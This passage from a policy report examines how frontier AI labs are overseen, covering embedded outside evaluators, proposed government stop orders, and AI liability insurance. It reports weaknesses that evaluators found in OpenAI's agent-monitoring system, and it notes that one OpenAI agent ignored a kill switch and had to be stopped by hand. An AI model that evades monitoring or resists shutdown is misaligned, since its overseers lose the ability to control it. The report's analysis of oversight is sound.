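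Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it has little of the independence from OpenAI that an auditor would have.

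| Evaluator and developer | Access | Funding | Publication | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, privileged material and model architecture | METR's own donations | No veto on findings; METR can contest redactions publicly | None announced |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Needs approval | None announced |
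| Accenture at Anthropic | Early stage, more limited than METR's | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | None announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Unclear | Two reports, subject to redaction | None announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one training run | METR takes no payment for evaluations | Reports planned | None announced |
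| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and safety documents | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Nothing on internal-only models | None announced, but the board committee gets the full findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Some lessons, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None announced |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen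 these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. That assessment will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep its promise.

### What evaluators with inside access have found

METR published its most detailed findings on 5 November, based on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's data and interviews with its staff. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, described this work as separate from the new embedded programme, but it is the closest available example of what such a programme could produce.

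METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and believed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. The models involved were unreleased, so nobody could have found this by testing Anthropic's products.

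METR also reported that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure deserves little weight, since it came from interviews and informal polls. METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The estimate of 1.9 is more reliable because it comes from benchmark scores, but METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

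METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment for themselves. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it leaves the public having to trust METR's reading of the evidence instead of Anthropic's.

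Evaluators have also tested OpenAI's internal safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so the terms Apollo and Transluce obtained in November are an improvement.

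### Too few people and too much material

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His firm sells security services, but the staffing problem he describes is real.

An invented example shows what a small team can and can't find. Suppose six evaluators each read 100 records of an AI agent's work a day. In a five-day week, they read 3,000. If a fraction r of all the records show serious misbehaviour and the evaluators read n records at random, their chance of finding at least one case is

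1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If one record in 1,000 shows misbehaviour, the evaluators have a 95% chance of finding a case within the week. If the rate is one in 100,000, their chance is 3%. Raising it to 95% would mean reading about 300,000 records, which would take 500 working days.

Evaluators can search for suspicious records instead of reading at random, and they can use AI to read for them. The team that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had three researchers and a total of six days on site, and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the analysis by these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

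A small team can still be useful when it has a narrow task. The two researchers at OpenAI found new weaknesses in three weeks, and a single METR employee did the same at Anthropic in March 2026. But a decision to release a model depends more on showing that no serious flaw remains, which is harder than finding a flaw.

### Who pays and who chooses

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says pooled or government money would be better in the long run. An evaluator that depends on a developer's payments has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

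More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on 18 September asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter set three minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

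Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Anthropic's chief executive said the deal would bring his company's largest deployment yet. A damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture sells to its clients. Readers of a favourable report would have good reason to want a second opinion, although these ties don't prove that Faculty's testers will be lenient.

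METR has fewer financial ties. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also has far less money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, while Accenture alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Anthropic.

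Developers also choose their evaluators. A company that dislikes a critical report could give its next contract, or its best access, to someone more lenient. Anthropic has so far let METR publish serious criticism, including the finding about the early warning threshold, but evaluators know that the company decides whether to invite them back. OpenAI goes further by screening the individual Transluce employees who will work on its premises. It needs some screening for security, but it could also use the screening to exclude a critic.

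Developers can also influence when the public hears about a problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that managers released a model on weak evidence.

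### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

A law could reduce these problems by requiring audits and limiting a developer's choice of auditor. Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have taken up bills on outside checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about them. Neither California bill, in that form, would have forced a developer to accept an audit. Because SB 813 would have rewarded certification, the state would have had to keep certifiers from competing by being lenient.

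The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 applies more directly to the largest developers, but it is voluntary. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilots may well satisfy the accord. If he is right, a company can meet the accord by giving limited access to evaluators it picked itself.

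None of the arrangements announced so far lets an evaluator stop a release. Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold nearly four months after the date of the models in question. A critical report can embarrass a developer or alert its board and customers, but the model stays in use unless one of them, or a government with the power to block it, acts on the findings.

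## The view that governments should be able to block or withdraw a model

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw can publish the finding, but a developer that disagrees can launch the model anyway. Supporters of a government veto think someone outside the company needs legal authority to stop the launch. They want developers to know that the government can overrule a bad decision, but most don't want officials to design the safeguards or run every test.

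How a government veto works depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A law can require a developer to show that its model is safe before selling it, as drug companies must with new medicines, or let the developer sell the model unless the government shows that it is dangerous. Supporters of a veto often point to medicines and aircraft, but the main bills in the US Congress would leave the burden of proof on the government.

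### The case for a government veto

An AI model could help start an epidemic that kills people who never used it. They never agreed to the developer's terms of service and could not have avoided the risk by choosing a different product. In the invented example at the start, the developer bore only a tenth of the loss from a serious flaw, so it skipped a test whose benefit to society was twice its cost. A government is accountable, though imperfectly, to the people in its own country who bear the rest of the loss.

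Voluntary restraint also fails if one company ignores good practice, because that company could endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Amodei made this argument in his November essay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Suppose six developers can each build a model that helps people make a pathogen, and each is 90% likely to hold its model back until the safeguards work. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If a law made each of them 99% likely to hold back, the chance would be about 94%. The law would also let careful companies wait without worrying that a less careful rival would overtake them. Anthropic gave that worry as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

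Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Amodei wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release if a model doesn't meet high safety standards. An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until the regulator has certified the design, and the regulator can ground the fleet later if it finds a fault. Drug regulators also require evidence before sale and can withdraw a drug afterwards.

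The comparison works less well on timing. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months. A regulator that spent even a year on each model would mostly be approving obsolete ones. Aviation regulators also have decades of crash records to learn from, but nobody has similar records for frontier AI.

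Amodei used to think it was too early for such a law. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so he feared that legislators would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) also described the risks on both sides. Premature rules could be ill-conceived, but waiting could mean tolerating high levels of risk. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in the meantime. Amodei decided that disclosure laws were no longer enough after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

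### What governments can do now

The European Union has the clearest legal power over frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also keep technical documentation and share some of it with companies that build on the model. It doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

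The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds a rule for deciding whether to go ahead. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by using measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and reassess the risks before proceeding.

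The developer still chooses the criteria and applies them, so this rule resembles the company policies described earlier. But a signatory can't drop the rule at will, because the Commission checks the company's compliance against the code. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. The developer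 can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The US has no comparable statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI can warn other officials about a model but can't make a developer delay its release. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has not formally authorised the centre.

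The executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give agencies early access but disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

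The government acted on a claim that someone could bypass a model's safeguards. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that the government followed no formal process and gave customers no notice. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Amodei called the concern vague and blamed a misunderstanding, but still argued that governments should be able to restrict dangerous technology.

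The federal government can therefore already force a model offline, at least when the developer hosts it. But Congress wrote export law to control who receives sensitive technology, and the law contains no test for whether a model is safe enough to release. Even someone who distrusts regulators might prefer a statute that specifies what officials must show and how a company can object.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents, and that the law protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release. A tougher bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build a way to shut their models down, but Governor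 Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same transparency requirements as SB 53, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Illinois has added compulsory audits, but those don't give the state a veto either.

The UK has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and can't block a launch. China has stronger powers over AI services offered to the public. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launch. Regulators can also order a provider to suspend a service. These rules focus largely on content and don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

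| Government | Can it stop a release? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, by requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall and fining a developer that refuses. No approval is needed before launch | Demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers for other breaches |
| US federal government | Not under any AI statute, though export controls had that effect in June 2026 | Ask for early access and test models by agreement |
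| California | No | Require published frameworks and incident reports, and fine developers |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | Require much the same disclosures |
| UK | No | Test models by agreement |
| China | Yes, for many services offered to the public | Require security assessments and suspend services |

### A stop order under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of the industry proposed so far.

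The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, act without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escape the control of its developer or user. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

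A stop order would work as follows:

1. A government-licensed evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
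3. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, supported by a written finding. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then in the appeals court there.

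These time limits protect the developer from an order that stays in force through neglect, but they also put pressure on the government. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) allows a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, so any hearing has to finish within 45 days. If the provisional order lapses first, the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.

The Secretary could bar only certain customers or uses, or allow a model back once it has particular safeguards. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The order would do little about weights the developer had already published.

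A developer that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about 7% of each day's revenue, which it might be willing to pay to keep an important model in service. The threat of prosecution for wilful violations would probably matter more to its executives.

The word "imminent" may be the bill's biggest weakness. The model in the invented example had a 2% chance of a flaw that would cost $10 billion. The summary gives no probability threshold for "material and imminent", so the Secretary would have to decide whether that risk qualifies and might then have to defend the decision in court.

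The bill's broader test would require companies' safeguards to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed evaluators would apply this test to the largest developers, and the government could fine a developer that refused to cooperate. But the Secretary could not stop a model merely because it failed the test. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

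### Anthropic's proposals and California's

Anthropic has proposed several versions of a blocking power. The first came in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials "block or deter" a deployment if the model carried a significant risk of catastrophe from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated AI research that makes the other dangers worse. The power would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations, so a large company would find it harder to treat them as a routine cost.

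In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, to issue the order, and no other agency could halt a model independently.

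The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg the bill represents the June framework. But the reported draft is narrower than the framework. It requires an imminent risk rather than a "significant" one, and its list of dangers leaves out automated AI research. A judge would also have to approve any halt in advance, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and defend the order later. Requiring a judge's approval better protects a developer against a politically motivated shutdown, but it could delay the response if a model were already spreading malware.

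Amodei went further again in his essay of 30 November, which sets out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
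- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.
- Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds.

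The last principle most resembles aviation rules, because a developer would have to meet a safety standard before it could proceed. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he hasn't proposed specific thresholds, and an agency would find it hard to decide what level of safety a given ability requires. Officials could halt models only through clear procedures, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

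His essay is also hard to reconcile with the October draft on state laws. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, whereas Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. OpenAI and other large companies have also made proposals, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* judged his more detailed.

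California's proposals of 18 November came from a panel of four experts that Newsom convened. The proposals would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards, license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. It could limit the use of AI to build more advanced AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

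| Proposal | Trigger for a block | What someone must show | Who decides | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Significant risk of catastrophic harm in four areas | An unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | The government | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing, court review and automatic expiry |
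| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Foreseeable and imminent danger above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or severe injuries | Enough evidence to persuade a judge | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No halt without a court order |
| California panel (18 November) | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | That officials consider the system dangerous | State officials | Depends on the bill that follows |
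| Amodei's principles (30 November) | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safety | Failure in required tests or against a safety standard | A regulator | Clear procedures |

A shutdown order also works only if people can shut the model down. In one incident this year, an OpenAI agent didn't respond to a kill switch and staff had to stop it manually, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. California's panel wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require similar abilities, including a way to cut off individual users without shutting down the whole service.

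Some politicians think these powers would still leave too many decisions to the companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI, which would remove the need to judge such models one by one.

### Would officials make good decisions?

Officials usually know less about a model than the people who built it. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. June's export controls may be an example, if he is right that officials misunderstood the danger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

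More money would help CAISI, and the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would authorise $100 million a year for it for three years. That is half of what Accenture alone expects to spend each year on its work with Anthropic. CAISI would still struggle to match AI companies' salaries or access to computing power.

Most of the proposals therefore rely on outside evaluators for much of the technical work. This reduces the need for expertise inside government, but officials would still have to judge the evidence and notice when an evaluator had been careless. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, doubts that required audits and risk reports will constrain a company determined to game them. He points out that Anthropic has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another that it actually uses.

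Another danger is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's essay discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks rules that only rich laboratories can afford to follow would protect them from competition.

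The size thresholds partly address this complaint. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a licensed evaluator. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would fall far below those thresholds, and a new competitor would face the full burden only after it had become very large.

A big developer might instead use its influence to get a law that covers all developers but rarely stops them. Anthropic's draft bill raises this concern because the company proposed a high bar for intervention in a law that would regulate it. The bar may still be right, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures, but legislators should ask independent experts how many plausible disasters would fall below it.

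A government could also use the power against a company it dislikes or to help one it favours. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and give the developer a hearing, which Anthropic didn't get before the June order. It would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might get round that limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign nationals.

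### Delay, secrecy and China

A regulator that had to approve every model would delay the safe ones along with the dangerous ones. Patients might wait longer for a better diagnostic tool, for example, and programmers for software fixes. Stop orders cause much less delay, because models reach the public unless officials intervene. But they also catch fewer dangerous models in time, because officials who don't examine a model before launch may learn of a danger only after people have started to use it.

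Blocking public release might also leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and the government. Agencies can already get early access to models under the June executive order, so if officials blocked a release, they and the developer might keep using abilities that nobody else had. Amodei warns in his June essay that powerful AI could help a government entrench itself, for instance with automated drones that obey unlawful orders.

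Both his November principles and the FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict internal use as well as release. That would stop a developer from quietly exploiting a model it couldn't sell. It would do less to limit the government's own use, since the official who controls the blocking power works for the same government that might want the model. Courts and Congress would have to check that use, and the FRONTIER Act would at least send every order to Congress.

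Competition with China is probably the most common argument against slowing American developers. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that lead, and a new wait would follow each major advance. But developers would lose less than the full wait, because they could continue other research, use older models to help and release the new one to customers. Amodei also favours tightening chip export controls and limiting China's remote access to data centres, which could preserve some of the lead.

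Speed is also less useful if China can steal the resulting models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a law requiring developers to secure their models before training more powerful ones could protect the American lead better than faster releases would. China already requires checks before many public launches, so American rules wouldn't necessarily pit American companies against unrestricted competitors.

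### The politics of a US veto

President Trump opposes binding limits on AI development and has called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Yet his administration took Anthropic's models away from the public and asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch. Because the administration uses this power while opposing laws that would define it, developers can't easily predict when it will intervene, and the public has no assurance that it will intervene when it should.

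Congress could try to overrule the president. Wiblin reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, overriding a veto would take about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks a strong bill would struggle to win that many Republican votes, although four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks narrower measures, or provisions attached to legislation that Congress has to pass, have a better chance.

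The FRONTIER Act had not had a committee hearing by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it could block large parts of California's plan. The official summary doesn't mention state shutdown powers, so there could be a dispute over whether California could still have them.

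California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised during the campaign to enforce the state's AI safety laws and set "firm guardrails". In September, Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that he had not committed to a kill switch or compulsory outside evaluation.

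## The view that liability and insurance should set the price of release

Congress may take years to decide when officials can block a model, but courts can already order a company to pay for harm it caused. People who favour liability want to rely more on that power. If the developer in the invented example had to pay for the whole loss from a serious flaw instead of a tenth of it, the extra round of tests would be worth twice what the company paid for it. The company would then run the tests without an official telling it to.

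Insurance turns the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. Because insurers pay for accidents, they have a reason to learn which safeguards prevent them and to charge less to companies that use those safeguards. No regulator has to know in advance whether filters, access limits or human approval work best. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "virtuous circle" in which companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, those practices become cheaper as they become standard, and more companies are then willing to use the technology.

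An insurer may also judge a system more strictly than an evaluator would, because an insurer that overlooks a flaw has to pay the claims, while an evaluator loses some of its reputation. Insurers that sell AI cover often run simulations to see how likely a system is to make errors. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes this as a de facto audit.

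Cyber insurance is the usual precedent. Applicants answer a long questionnaire about their security and pay lower premiums if their controls are good. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on an OECD website, says insurers' requirements have raised standards across many companies, but gives no figures for the improvement.

### How an underwriter sets a price

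An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept a risk and what to charge for it. The starting point is the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim (p) multiplied by its likely size (L). The underwriter adds a charge for uncertainty (u), because the estimate of p may be too low, and a charge for correlated claims (c), because many customers might claim at once. Leaving out the insurer's running costs and profit,

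premium = p × L + u + c.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The underwriter estimates a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, which is an expected loss of $100,000, and adds $50,000 for uncertainty and $30,000 for correlation, for a premium of $180,000. If the company makes a person approve every large payment, the underwriter might halve both the chance of a claim and the charge for uncertainty. The premium would fall to $105,000, so the approval step would save the company money if it cost less than $75,000 a year.

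The charge for correlation stays small when customers' accidents are unrelated. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, will face on average 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will be between 70 and 130 in more than 99 years out of 100, so $130 million will almost always cover them.

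Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the danger is a faulty update that would harm them all. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the average annual cost is still $100 million. But on average, nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the insurer owes $10 billion. If investors want 8% a year for risking that much capital, the capital costs $800 million a year, or $80,000 per customer, compared with $240 per customer for the extra $30 million of capital needed when accidents are independent. Adding the expected loss of $10,000 brings the total to $90,000 a year, which few companies would pay to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

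As an insurer signs up more customers, independent claims become more predictable, but the loss from a shared failure grows. Real customers' risks are partly shared and partly independent, since a bank and a hospital may use the same model in very different ways. Even if shared failures made up only a tenth of the expected loss in this example, an insurer could still face a $10 billion bill once in a thousand years.

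A regulator could also set off correlated claims by withdrawing a model. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, every customer lost access at once.

### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Many US insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, a data company. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims for injury and property damage. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions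 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use Verisk's exclusions or their own versions, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by midyear. The article's headline is misleading because the review counted filings with state regulators, not policies. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but some insurers file without a firm plan to do so. AIG, for example, said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

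Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. One of their drafters at Verisk told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

Most insured AI risk therefore remains in policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Aon, an insurance broker, puts this "silent" share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times. Silent cover helps a company that suffers a loss, but it does little to make AI safer, because an insurer that hasn't noticed it is covering AI can't charge less to a company that uses AI carefully.

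Exclusions solve that problem by leaving the risk with the customer, who sometimes may not realise it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing several types of policy independently, so one accident could end up covered by none of them. Cyber policies have changed least. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

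The exclusions may narrow over time. In *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), two lawyers note that insurers responded to Covid-19 and cryptocurrency with broad exclusions and later adjusted them. The lawyers also expect courts to read the AI exclusions narrowly.

### Specialist cover and the evidence behind it

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, a reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, advertises the same limit for AI agents, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. Cowbell will start selling a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses on 1 January 2027. The policy covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National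 Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

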